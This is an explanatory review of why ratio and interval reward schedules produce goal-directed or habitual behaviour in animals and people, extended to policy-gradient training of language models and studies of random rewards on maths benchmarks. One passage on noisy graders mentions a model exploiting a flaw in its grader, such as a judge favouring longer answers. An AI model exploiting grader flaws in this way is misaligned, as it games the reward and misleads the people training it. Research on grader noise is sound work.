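The preference for the richer ratio dispenser fits both theories. *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate* separates them by comparing two kinds of interval schedule. Only a theory based on probability predicts a difference in pressing between the two, and there was none. An insensitive task could also produce this null result, but the same participants pressed faster on ratio than on interval schedules, whether the experimenter had matched reward probability or reward rate.

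### Do ratings and pressing express one belief?

The simplest account would be that people learn a single strength for the connection between action and outcome, and that both their ratings and their pressing depend on it. Both measures are higher on ratio schedules, and both tend to rise and fall with ΔP. In a brain-imaging study described by Perez and colleagues, Tanaka, Balleine and O'Doherty (2008) calculated the relation between responses and rewards much as Baum had proposed. People's causal ratings and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex both followed this measure. Damage to that region had made rats keep pressing when pellets came regardless of what they did.

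Perez and Soto (2020), in *Evidence for a dissociation between causal beliefs and instrumental actions*, concluded that what people do can differ from what their causal beliefs would predict. Shanks and Dickinson had already found a hint of this when the outcome was delayed, as people gave the action some causal credit without pressing more.

A dissociation between pressing rates and causal ratings doesn't by itself refute Pérez and Dickinson's theory. In their model, pressing depends on both habit strength and goal-directed strength, while a causal rating would presumably reflect only goal-directed strength. Two people could therefore hold the same belief but press at different speeds because one had the stronger habit. But if two schedules have the same probability of reward and training is short, the habits they produce should be about equally strong. Faster pressing on the ratio schedule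 should then come with higher causal ratings, and faster pressing without higher ratings would count against the theory.

Another difficulty is that pressing changes the evidence a person sees. On an RI 60 s schedule, someone who presses twice a minute is rewarded about once every three presses, while someone who presses 60 times a minute is rewarded about once every 61. If they rate the action differently, the difference in pressing may have caused the difference in belief, rather than the reverse. People who press constantly also never find out what happens when they stop. They may also infer from their own effort that an action they perform so often must be effective. In Reed's experiments, people pressed faster on the schedule with the higher ratings. One could test whether effort explains the ratings by showing recordings of other people's presses and rewards to observers who don't press.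 If the observers also rated the ratio recordings higher, their own effort could not be the reason.

Instructions and people's own rules also make the results harder to interpret. *The rule-based insensitivity effect* is a systematic review of research on people who keep following a rule after it has stopped being accurate. A participant who decides early on that steady pressing works best may never find out what changing speed would do. Perez and colleagues told their participants that it was better to insert coins at some times than at others. This probably made people vary their speed, which a correlation requires, but it also gave them a rule to follow. Everyone received the same advice, so the advice alone can't have produced the preference for the ratio dispenser, though it could have made that preference larger or smaller.

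Reed (2020), in *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task*, compared people who responded with and without a second task. With the second task, people responded much as animals do, including faster on ratio than on interval schedules. Without it, their behaviour looked more like learning about probabilities. In Reed's devaluation experiments, the second task is counting backwards aloud, which is meant to keep people from forming verbal rules. If it works, people press most like rats when they are least able to reason in words, yet giving a causal rating requires that kind of reasoning. This is a good reason not to treat a rating as a direct report of whatever controls the pressing.

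### Devaluing a currency

In *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*, Reed tested devaluation in 640 students across six experiments. They played an investment game with two countries, each with its own currency. Pressing the space bar cost one unit of the local currency and sometimes returned 40. Participants visited each country four times, staying each time until they had earned ten returns. They then learned that one of the currencies had fallen to a thousandth of its value, and visited each country four more times, for one minute each, without any returns.

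People tend to press in bouts. Reed counted a press as the start of a bout if it came more than a second after the previous one. On Reed's account, the start of a bout is a habit triggered by the surroundings, and the presses that follow are goal-directed. Ratio and interval schedules with the same rate of reward should then produce equally many bouts, but the ratio schedule should produce more presses in each. Devaluation would therefore reduce total pressing more on the ratio schedule, even though both schedules produce both kinds of press. In Pérez and Dickinson's model, by contrast, the habitual and goal-directed systems both contribute to every press.

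Two of the experiments included an interval schedule called RI+, on which faster pressing shortens the average wait:

a = (i/n) × b

Here a is the average wait before a press can earn the next return, i is the time since the last return, n is the number of presses in that time, and b is the size of the ratio that the schedule imitates. With b at 60, someone who presses once a second waits 60 seconds on average, and someone who presses twice a second waits 30. Pressing faster therefore earns more, as on a ratio schedule, but a long pause still makes the next press more likely to earn a return, as on an interval schedule. On the regulated-probability schedule, pressing faster does not earn more, and a long pause does not make the next press more likely to earn a return.

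| Schedule | Participants | Less pressing overall in the devalued country? | Less pressing within bouts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR 25 | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| RI 15 s | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| RR 10, RR 30 and RR 60 | 120 | Yes, in the groups combined | Yes, in the groups combined |
| RI 10 s and RI 30 s | 80 | Yes | Yes, combined with RI 60 s |
| RI 60 s | 40 | No | Yes, combined with RI 10 s and RI 30 s |
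| RR 60 (fourth schedule comparison) | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| RI 45 s | 50 | No | No |
| RI+ 60 | 50 | No | Yes |
| RR 60 (with earlier training) | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| RI 40 s (with earlier training) | 40 | No | Yes |
| RI+ 60 (with earlier training) | 40 | No | Yes |
| RI+ 60 after training to vary speed | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| RI+ 60 after training to keep speed steady | 40 | No | No |

The comparison of RR 60, RI 45 s and RI+ 60 is the most informative, because people earned similar numbers of returns per minute on all three (1.7, 1.4 and 1.6). The effect of devaluation differed between the schedules (p < 0.001), a difference that several of the mouse experiments did not test directly. Making returns depend on speed restored some sensitivity to devaluation on RI+ 60, an interval schedule that still rewarded pauses. This supports the feedback function as a cause of the difference, although the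 effect on RI+ 60 appeared only within bouts (p = 0.024). On ordinary interval schedules, devaluation reduced overall pressing when returns were frequent but not when they were rare, which agrees with Garr's results on reward density in rats.

In the last experiment, Reed tried to change how much of the relation people experienced. Before the main task, some participants earned returns only when they changed their speed, and others only when they kept it steady. Only the first group was then sensitive to devaluation, as the rate-correlation theory predicts. However, to check that the training had worked, Reed compared how quickly the groups earned returns and found no difference, which doesn't show that the people trained to vary their speed kept doing so in the main task.

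The evidence for dividing habits and actions at the start of a bout is weaker. Reed analysed bout starts and presses within bouts separately, but did not test whether devaluation affected one more than the other. In the first five experiments, people started no more than about a dozen bouts a minute, and fewer once returns stopped, so a further drop would have been hard to detect. In the last experiment, the number of bout starts differed between the two countries when Reed combined the periods before and after the collapse (p < 0.001), though devaluation had no significant effect of its own. For the three ratio schedules in the second experiment, the reported test statistic for presses within bouts corresponds to a p of about 0.05, not the 0.005 in the paper.

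It is also unclear why the collapse didn't reduce bout starts. Reed proposes that these starts depend on the value of the surroundings, and a country should be less attractive once its currency is worthless. Reed suggests that the first press may remind people of the return, so that only later presses depend on its value. Recordings of rats could help test this account, which predicts that devaluation should leave mostly isolated presses. Yamada and Toda's network model leads to a similar prediction.

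### How far the human results support the animal ones

In humans, the evidence that the schedule affects response rate is stronger than the evidence that it affects sensitivity to devaluation. People press faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, or prefer them, in several tasks and with reward matched in different ways. The evidence for an effect on sensitivity to devaluation comes mainly from one task, Reed's. People also pressed faster on the ratio schedules in that task, so their response rate could drop more when a currency lost its value.

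The task also differs from a rat's devaluation test. Participants used the same key in both countries, so they could press less simply because a country's name or picture signalled that its money was worthless, without remembering what pressing had earned. Crimmins and colleagues found the same problem with separate levers.

The collapse also made pressing cheaper, as Reed acknowledges, because each press still cost one unit of a currency that was now nearly worthless. On RR 60, a press cost one unit and returned two thirds of a unit on average, so people lost money by pressing and did it during training only because a visit ended after ten returns. Someone who worked this out would have pressed less in the country whose currency had kept its value. People instead pressed less in the country whose currency had collapsed, so they probably reacted to the news about the currency without calculating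 what a press would gain them.

Where devaluation had no effect, habit is only one possible explanation. Ignorance of the outcome is an unlikely one, because everyone knew which currency a press could earn. But after only 40 returns in each country, people on the lean interval schedules may not have learned whether pressing faster was worthwhile. Experimenters have often failed to produce habits in people with far more practice, so Reed's results are better evidence that the schedule affects how people respond to a devalued outcome than that interval schedules produce habits.

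## When a habit is the rational way to act

Several theorists argue that a rat may be acting rationally even when it wastes effort pressing for food it would refuse, because keeping track of what an action brings also takes effort, which a habit avoids. This argument suggests another explanation for the effect of the schedule. Extra pressing earns almost nothing on an interval schedule, so the animal may have too little to gain from tracking the outcome.

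### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Goal-directed control costs time, memory or data.
2. Its benefit is the reward an animal gains by adjusting its behaviour when circumstances change.
3. On an interval schedule, adjusting how fast one presses hardly changes the reward, so the benefit is small.
4. A habit is therefore the better policy on an interval schedule.

The first two premises amount to a simple rule. A habit is better when

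pG < C

where p is the chance that circumstances change enough to make different behaviour worthwhile, G is what the animal would then gain by adjusting, and C is the cost of staying ready to adjust.

Planning can take a lot of computation. Carvalho and colleagues describe a standard planning method, value iteration, in which the work grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of situations. With 5 actions and 100 situations, a single pass takes about 50,000 steps, while a learner with stored values only has to compare five numbers. But a rat with one lever needs only a step or two to get from "pressing brings pellets" to "I don't want pellets", so C should be small in the experiments that the argument is meant to explain.

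Habits also provide some of the benefit of tracking the outcome. Perez and Dickinson propose that a general appetite, which they call drive, multiplies habit strength. A habitual rat would then press less when it isn't hungry, without representing any particular food. If they are right, tracking the outcome brings an extra benefit only when one food loses its value while the animal still wants others.

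### Slowing down and stopping

The premise about interval schedules is true of how fast an animal presses, but a devaluation test concerns whether it should press at all. Two rats that each press 60 times a minute illustrate the difference, one on RI 60 s and the other on a ratio schedule with the same chance of reward per press, about one in 61.

| Change in behaviour | Effect on RI 60 s | Effect on the matching ratio schedule |
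|---|---|---|
| Pressing half as fast for wanted food | Loses 1.6% of the food | Loses 50% of the food |
| Stopping while the food is wanted | Loses all the food | Loses all the food |
| Stopping when the food is unwanted | Saves 60 presses a minute | Saves 60 presses a minute |

An interval-trained rat has good reason not to care exactly how fast it presses, but that doesn't give it a reason to ignore what the food is worth. Once the food is worthless, G is the effort the rat saves by stopping, which is the same on both schedules if the two rats press equally fast. The schedule doesn't affect how often foods lose their value, so p is also the same. Remembering that pressing produces grain pellets should take no more memory on one schedule than on the other. The simple argument therefore supports indifference to rate much better than indifference to value, and only indifference to value counts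 as a habit by the devaluation test.

A formal theory could still close this gap if it gave a reason why the costs or benefits of tracking value differ between schedules.

### Trusting the less uncertain estimate

The most influential theory comes from Daw, Niv and Dayan's *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), which proposed that the brain computes the value of each action in two ways and uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. They call the model-based method tree search and the model-free method caching.

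Tree search and caching are prone to different errors. Tree search uses data efficiently, because one new experience immediately affects the value of every action that could lead to it. But it has to approximate when the tree is large, and Daw and colleagues represent the resulting errors as noise that accumulates with each step of the search. Caching doesn't add this noise, but it updates each value from the stored value of the next situation, so new information about the reward takes many trials to affect the values of earlier actions.

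In their simulations, an animal had to press a lever and then enter the food tray. Early in training, when data were scarce, tree search gave more certain value estimates than caching. Later, caching gave more certain estimates for the lever press, and devaluation no longer affected the simulated animal's pressing. For entering the tray, which is one step closer to the food, the estimates from tree search remained more certain. The theory thus predicts that actions near the reward remain goal-directed for longer. Balleine and colleagues found something similar after a single pairing of sucrose with illness, when only the action nearest the reward declined.

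The model also explains why training with two actions and two foods preserves goal-directed control. The simulated animal assumes that the world may change, so it gives old experience less weight and never becomes completely certain. When it has more actions and outcomes to learn about, it has less recent data on each one, and it tends to use tree search when data are scarce.

These simulations use separate trials in which the right sequence of actions always produces food, so they contain neither ratio nor interval schedules. Extending the model to schedules doesn't obviously help explain the 1983 result. Food at random intervals needn't make an animal more uncertain, because Daw and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from risk. A rat that has learned that each press has exactly a one-in-twenty chance of producing food faces risk on every press, but it isn't uncertain about the value of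 pressing. On an interval schedule, a learner that took account of the time since its last press would have more situations to learn about and less data on each. According to the model, that should favour tree search and make interval-trained animals more goal-directed, which is the opposite of the 1983 result.

On the usual account of incentive learning, the goal-directed system learns what a devalued food is now worth when the rat tastes it a second time. Daw and colleagues suggest that the second taste instead makes tree search more certain, so that it wins control of behavior from caching. Their account, unlike the usual one, predicts that rats with damage to the caching system shouldn't need the second taste, because caching would no longer compete with tree search.

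### Whether deliberation is worth the time

Mehdi Keramati, Amir Dezfouli and Payam Piray put a price on deliberation in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011). They assume that goal-directed control gives the true value of an action but takes time, while habit gives an estimate at once. The animal should deliberate about an action only if

VPI > R̄τ

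VPI, the value of perfect information, is the improvement the animal can expect from learning the action's true value. R̄ is the average reward per second and τ is the time deliberation takes, so R̄τ is the reward the animal could have earned in the meantime.

Information is valuable only if it could change the choice. Suppose the habit system estimates the value of pressing as either 0.4 or 0.8, with equal probability, and the best alternative is worth 0.5. Pressing looks better on average, but if its true value is 0.4, the animal gains 0.1 by switching. The value of perfect information is therefore half of 0.1, or 0.05. If the average reward is 0.1 per second and deliberation takes 0.3 seconds, the animal forgoes 0.03 of reward by deliberating, so deliberating is worthwhile. After more training, the estimate might narrow to between 0.55 and 0.65. Pressing is then better whatever its exact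 value, so deliberating has no benefit.

The model reproduces the classic effect of practice. Simulated animals were sensitive to devaluation after 40 rewarded trials but not after 240, and they had stopped deliberating after roughly 100. Similarly, rats in mazes at first pause where the path divides and look back and forth between the options, but they do so less often as training continues. The model also predicts that habitual animals will eventually start deliberating again during a long extinction test and press less, because as the average reward falls, they forgo less reward by taking time to deliberate.

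Keramati and colleagues explain why two levers protect against habits differently from Daw and colleagues. If two foods are about equally attractive, the animal never becomes sure which lever is better, so knowing their exact values remains useful. Goal-directed control should therefore persist even if both levers produce the same food, but disappear if one food is much better than the other. The rate-correlation theory also predicts a habit when one food is much better, because the animal would rarely leave the better lever, but it predicts a habit when the food is the same too. Holland's rats did form habits when two actions earned the same food. Keramati and colleagues don't accept this as a test because, by their description, the two actions were trained in separate sessions, so the rats would never have chosen between them.

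The reward lost by deliberating does not explain why rats are more goal-directed on ratio schedules than on interval schedules. In the probability-matched half of the 1983 experiment, the ratio-trained rats probably earned more pellets per minute, so deliberating should have lost them more food and made them more habitual, yet they were the goal-directed group. In the half that matched the rate of reward, both groups should have lost about the same amount. The same reasoning predicts more habit on rich interval schedules than on lean ones. Hu and colleagues found this pattern, but Garr and colleagues found the reverse.

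### How much the options differ

The psychologist Mimi Liljeholm comes closer to the original argument with a measure of how much an animal's or person's options differ in what they lead to. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, calls this instrumental divergence. For two actions, the formula is

ID = ½ Σ T₁(o) log[T₁(o)/T*(o)] + ½ Σ T₂(o) log[T₂(o)/T*(o)]

where T₁(o) and T₂(o) are the probabilities that the first and second action lead to outcome o, and T* is the average of the two distributions. If both actions lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, divergence is zero. If they never lead to the same outcome, it reaches its maximum, which is 1 bit when the logarithm has base 2.

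The measure does not depend on how much you currently want the outcomes. Suppose one action usually brings food and another usually brings water, and you are equally hungry and thirsty. Both actions have the same value now, but after a large meal you will want the water more, and you can get it by choosing the second action. If both actions brought food and water in the same proportions, switching would make no difference. Liljeholm argues that deliberation is wasted in that case, and that a reflexive or even random choice might be better.

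People seem to value having options whose outcomes differ. Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, found that people preferred high divergence when expected value and the variety of outcomes were the same. Liljeholm also describes a brain-imaging study that compared high divergence with none and examined the right supramarginal gyrus, a region involved in telling one's own effects from external events. People whose activity in this region differed more between the two conditions also showed a larger difference in sensitivity to devaluation.

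Whether divergence explains the schedule effect depends on which options one compares. When the two rats in the table press once a second, each has about a 15% chance of getting a pellet in any ten seconds. Halving the speed lowers this chance to about 8% on the ratio schedule but leaves it almost unchanged on the interval schedule. The divergence between fast and slow pressing is about 0.01 bits on the ratio schedule and practically zero on the interval schedule. The divergence between pressing and not pressing is about 0.08 bits on both.

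An animal that chose only among speeds of pressing would thus have a reason to stop deliberating on an interval schedule. But a rat can always choose not to press, and that is the option that matters after devaluation. Divergence better explains why goal-directed control persists when two levers earn different foods. When one food loses its value, a rat that knows which lever earns which food can work for the other food instead of just saving effort.

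### Simpler policies

A policy can also be mentally demanding because it depends on too many details of the situation. Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman developed this idea under the name policy compression, and Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) use it to study the mental effort of decisions. They measure this effort by the policy's complexity, the amount of information an agent's actions carry about its situation. If a rat presses whether a light is on or off, its policy has a complexity of zero. If it always presses when the light is on and never when it is off, and the light is on half the time, the complexity is 1 bit.

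When an agent can afford only limited complexity, its best policy is

π(a|s) ∝ P(a)e^(βQ(s,a))

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, P(a) is how often the agent performs that action across all situations, and Q(s,a) is the value of the action in situation s. β is larger for agents that can handle more complexity. When β is small, the agent mostly repeats its usual actions.

Suppose a rat presses on 80% of occasions and rests on the others. It then stops wanting the food, so pressing is worth 0 and resting 0.5. With β at 1, it would still press 71% of the time. With β at 10, it would press less than 3% of the time. The contrast looks very much like the difference between a habit and a goal-directed action, although the formula contains only one system.

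If the situation includes whether the rat wants the food, the theory also shows when ignoring this is reasonable. A policy of pressing only for wanted food has a complexity of 1 bit if the rat wants the food half the time. If the rat goes off the food 1% of the time, the complexity is only 0.08 bits, but knowing about the change is also useful on only 1% of occasions. These figures are the same for ratio and interval schedules. The schedule matters more for timing, because a pause makes the next press more likely to produce food only on an interval schedule. A rat with limited capacity might ignore the time since its last press and press steadily, but that wouldn't explain why it was insensitive to the food's value.

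### The effort of pressing fast

Niv's model of response rate, which weighs the extra reward from responding faster against the extra effort, offers a more promising way to make the benefits differ. Suppose the effort of each press is proportional to the speed of pressing, so that effort per minute grows with the square of the speed. The animal should then choose the speed B that maximises

vY − cB²

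where Y is the number of pellets per minute, v is the value of a pellet and c sets how tiring it is to press fast. If c makes 60 presses a minute the best speed on RR 20, the best speed on RI 60 s is only about 10.

This difference remains even when the two schedules have the same probability of reward per press. At 10 presses a minute on RI 60 s, about one press in 11 earns a pellet. On a ratio schedule that also rewarded one press in 11, the best speed would be about 109 presses a minute. If n is the probability that a press is rewarded, one more press per minute adds n pellets per minute on the ratio schedule (here 1/11) but only n² on the interval schedule (here 1/121).

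Niv's model-free learner can't explain the difference in sensitivity to devaluation, but its treatment of effort can repair part of the rational argument. In the model, effort per minute rises with the square of the press rate, so a rat that presses 60 times a minute expends 36 times as much effort as one that presses 10 times. It therefore saves far more effort by stopping when the food becomes worthless. In the rule pG < C, G would then be larger on the ratio schedule, so goal-directed control would more often be worthwhile.

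On this version of the argument, hard work keeps an animal goal-directed, and the schedule matters only because it affects how hard the animal works. The experiment by Wiltgen and colleagues is weak evidence against this, because ratio-trained and interval-trained mice pressed at similar rates but only the ratio-trained mice were sensitive to devaluation. A better test would train two groups of rats on an interval schedule, one with a heavy lever and one with a light lever. If saved effort is what matters, the rats with the heavy lever should be more sensitive to devaluation, even if they press no faster.

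### Habits from repetition

The 2019 model by Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig does produce the schedule effect. In this model, habits grow through repetition alone. This fits the experimental definition of habit that Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, contrasts with the one in earlier computational models. The simplest rule of this kind is

H ← H + α(a − H)

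where H is the strength of the habit, α is a learning rate, and a is 1 if the animal has just performed the action and 0 if it hasn't. Reward does not appear in the rule. It affects habits only indirectly, because animals repeat actions that pay.

In the rate-matched half of the 1983 experiment, a model based on repetition alone would wrongly predict stronger habits in the ratio-trained rats, because they made more presses for the same number of pellets. Miller and co-workers avoid this prediction by adding an arbiter, a mechanism that sets how much each system contributes to behaviour. It gives goal-directed control more weight when outcomes depend strongly on actions, and less when they don't. Interval schedules have a weaker contingency, so they lead to habits sooner.

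The objection that these assumptions are arbitrary has some force, since the arbiter produces the schedule effect only because the modellers made it respond to contingency. The cost-benefit argument partly justifies this choice, as an animal whose actions make little difference gains little by deliberating, but the justification depends on how contingency is measured. When the experimenter matches reward per press, the simple probability difference is the same on both schedules, so the arbiter can tell them apart only by measuring how reward changes with the speed of pressing. This measure is very close to the rate correlation, and it does not explain why an animal that gains nothing by changing speed should also ignore what the food is worth.

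Perhaps a rat can't separate adjusting its pressing speed from responding to changes in the food's value, because it uses the same representation of what pressing does for both. If it stopped using this representation because adjusting its speed brought no benefit, it would also stop responding to devaluation. Its insensitivity to value would then be a side effect of sensibly saving mental effort, and the rat would be rational only within the limits of how its brain works.

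To test whether rats weigh the benefit of tracking the food's value, an experiment could vary how often the food loses its value during training. Some rats would eat their fill of the food they earn before half of their sessions on an interval schedule, and others would eat the same amount after those sessions. If rats do weigh the benefit, frequent changes in value should keep the first group goal-directed. The rate-correlation theory predicts little difference, because the 400-second memory it assumes is too short to compare one session with another. Both groups would also need to taste the food separately while full before the test, so that incentive learning couldn't explain the result.

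## How closely reward follows action in machine reinforcement learning

People who train machines by reward also determine, sometimes unintentionally, how much the reward depends on what the learner does. Reward depends closely on the answer when a program checks a maths problem, and less closely when a distracted person rates the work. The effect on the learner depends on how training turns rewards into changes in behaviour. Language models usually learn from reward through policy-gradient methods, which work differently from the model-free rule described earlier.

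### Policy-gradient training

A policy is the rule that gives the learner's probability of each action in each situation. Policy-gradient training adjusts these probabilities directly:

1. The model samples several answers to the same question, using its current probabilities.
2. A grader scores each answer.
3. The training program subtracts a baseline, such as the group's average score, from each score.
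4. It changes the model so that answers above the baseline become more likely and answers below it less likely.

Each answer contributes a change of

Δw = η(r − b)∇log π(a)

where w stands for the model's adjustable numbers (its weights), η is the size of the step, r is the score and b is the baseline. π(a) is the probability the model gives to answer a, and ∇log π(a) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that answer more likely. The difference r − b estimates the advantage, which is how much better an answer does than the model's average answer. It resembles the prediction error of a model-free learner, but here it changes the tendency to act instead of correcting a stored value.

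If reward ignores the action, every answer has the same expected score. The average score is then also that value, so the expected advantage of every answer is zero. Even a badly chosen baseline wouldn't favour any answer on average. The probabilities of all the answers must sum to 1, so

Σ π(a)∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0

and equal pushes towards all the answers cancel out.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, describe Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular version of the method that also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. They prove that when a coin flip decides each score, the advantages are symmetric around zero.

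### Eight sampled answers

Suppose a model gives eight answers and all of them score 1. The average is 1, so every advantage is 0 and the model doesn't change. The same happens if all eight score 0.

Now suppose the grader gives a score of 1 to two answers picked at random and 0 to the other six. The average is 0.25, so the two picked answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. This time the update does change the model, making the two picked answers more likely regardless of their quality. But each answer had a one-in-four chance of being picked, so its expected advantage was 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × (−0.25) = 0.

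Over many updates, these random pushes mostly cancel, so the model wanders. If one answer appears once in each of 64 updates, its random advantages typically add up to about 3.5 in either direction. If the grader instead rewarded that answer every time, along with one other, every update would push the model the same way, and the total would be 64 × 0.75 = 48.

### Three kinds of looseness

Reward can stop rising with effort, as on an interval schedule. If an agent tries pressing 30 and then 60 times a minute, the advantages of the two speeds are −0.75 and 0.75 pellets a minute on RR 20, but only −0.008 and 0.008 on RI 60 s. On the interval schedule, the agent therefore gets almost no signal to press faster.

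Reward can also be partly unrelated to the action. If a grader scores correctly 80% of the time and otherwise flips a coin, a right answer scores 1 90% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time. The expected gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.8, and the coin flips add noise to each update. Errors can also be systematic. If a judge always prefers longer answers, reward depends closely on the model's behaviour, but on the wrong feature of it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy graders, concludes that the pattern of errors strongly affects the outcome of training. So does the model's starting behaviour, since a model can't exploit a flaw in the grader if it never produces answers that trigger it.

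Finally, reward can come late, and a single score at the end doesn't show which of many earlier actions earned it. Forgetting may be the difficulty for a rat, but a training program keeps a complete record of the model's actions.

| Training task | How reward is loosely tied to action |
|---|---|
| Problems with checkable answers | One score arrives after a long chain of reasoning |
| Answers scored by people or by another model | Scores vary for reasons unrelated to the answer, and also come at the end |
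| Collecting a resource that refills | Extra visits bring little extra reward |
| Bonus for staying alive | All safe actions earn the same, and mistakes may cost reward only later |

Training on problems with checkable answers otherwise resembles a ratio schedule. A model that solves a problem one time in five has the same chance at every attempt, however recently it succeeded. But the training program fixes the number of attempts, so the model can't earn more by answering faster. It can vary how long it reasons, and if accuracy levels off as answers get longer, extra reasoning adds little reward, like extra lever pressing on an interval schedule.

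Simulated robots learning to walk often receive a bonus for staying alive, a fixed amount for each moment they stay upright. A clumsy step therefore earns the same bonus as a graceful one unless it leads to a fall. If all eight attempts in a group last until the time limit, the bonus adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the advantages, which depend on differences between the scores.

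### Learners on sources that refill

Researchers use bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, to study resources that refill. In *Recovering Bandits* (2019), the reward from an option depends on how long ago the learner last chose it, so always choosing the same option is a poor strategy. A variable-interval bandit similarly puts one or more options on an interval schedule.

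Whether a learner responds to the difference between ratio and interval schedules depends on how far into the future its training counts rewards. Suppose an agent decides every second whether to press. On an RI 60 s schedule it presses 30 times a minute, and one press in 31 earns a pellet. If training credits each decision only with the reward in that second, pressing has the same advantage as on a ratio schedule with the same chance of reward per press. If training also counts later rewards, an extra press adds 1/31 of a pellet on the ratio schedule but only about 1/961 on the interval schedule, because the agent would usually have collected the same pellet soon anyway.

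In *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, Sakai and Fukai (2008) proved that a learner that tries to maximise reward, but ignores how its past choices affect the current reward from each option, ends up following the matching law. Its share of choices for each option equals that option's share of the rewards, so every option it uses yields the same reward per choice.

Their example is a two-option task that resembles an interval schedule because option 1 has to recover after each choice. Option 1 always gives a reward if the learner chose option 2 last time, and never does if it chose option 1. Option 2 gives a reward 20% of the time after option 1 and 40% of the time after itself. A learner that matches chooses option 1 75% of the time and averages 0.25 rewards per choice. It would average 0.45 if it chose option 1 at random only 25% of the time, and 0.6 if it alternated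 between the options.

Actor-critic learners, which combine a policy with learned value estimates, settled on matching in this task, as did a simpler policy-gradient learner. Q-learning, which stores a value for each action, didn't match, and its most decisive version ended up choosing only option 2. Memory can solve the problem, as shown in a harder task where reward depended on the current choice and the previous two. An actor-critic that could take those earlier choices into account earned the maximum reward.

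Matching loses much less reward when both options are ordinary interval schedules. Suppose a reward becomes available with a 10% chance per step at one option and 5% at the other. A learner that chooses at random with fixed probabilities does best by choosing the richer option 68% of the time, and matching leads to the same split. This yields 0.141 rewards per step, compared with 0.1 from always choosing the richer option. But if the second option instead gives a reward on 20% of choices regardless of history, matching leads to choosing the first option 44% of the time. This yields 0.2 rewards per step, the same as never choosing the first option, whereas choosing it only 14% of the time would yield 0.234.

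In simulations with two to ten interval options, *Matching provides efficient decisions* found that a matching learner collected 86.7% of the possible reward after evaluating the options once. A maximising learner needed 29 evaluations on average to do as well, and a greedy one collected only 54.1%. *Spatio-Temporal Credit Assignment in Neuronal Population Learning* tested a network of simulated neurons on a choice between a steady option and one that refilled at variable intervals. The network had no record of its past choices, yet it earned nearly as much as the best strategy of choosing at random with fixed probabilities. This result is consistent with Sakai and Fukai's proof, which applies only to learners that ignore how their choices affect later rewards.

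More complex agents can also learn when to leave a source of reward. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) reports that agents learned to forage among patches in a simulated 3D world. Their behaviour was close to optimal, given how heavily their training discounted later rewards.

### Random rewards in language-model training

Rewarding a language model at random can improve its accuracy, even though a reward that ignores the answers has an expected advantage of zero. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500. Its accuracy before training was 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised this by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4, and rewarding only incorrect answers raised it by 24.1. Models from the Llama and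 OLMo families gained little from random rewards or got worse.

Part of the explanation is a skill the Qwen model already had. Before this training, 65% of its answers included Python code, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

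The reason random rewards should favour code is less clear. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far an update can raise the probability of each token, the small pieces of text a model produces one at a time. With the usual limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping could therefore turn random updates into a bias towards whatever the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some runs still improved by chance.

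Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their runs with the same model, accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times larger than clipping's contribution. They suggest that stronger models benefit from random rewards because these models produce fewer wrong answers for the rewards to reinforce. This explains why random rewards harm stronger models less, but it explains less well why the rewards help them.

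Others suspect that the model had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found gains for the Qwen model but not for Llama. *Checking the Checkers* notes that the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On problems the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Chen and colleagues also found gains in a stronger Llama model, but this is weak evidence against memorisation because its parent models may have seen the test too.

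Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the problem by using newly generated arithmetic questions. They compared two saved versions of one OLMo model, one from the end of its main training on web text and one from soon after the start of a further stage on more carefully chosen data. They trained both versions on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each of two sets of answers. The later version gained an average of 4.5 points with one set and 13.7 with the other, while the earlier version gained 0.6 and 2.9. The effect of random rewards therefore depends on the learner as well as on which answers happen to earn them.

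These gains are also unreliable. Mao and colleagues found that the average change in accuracy from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points across twelve saved versions from the later stage, and exceeded 10 points in only three. For the version from the end of the main training, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Random rewards have an expected advantage of zero, so they don't favour any particular answer, but the updates still change the model and, in some models, can bring out an existing skill.

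### Identical copies with and without control

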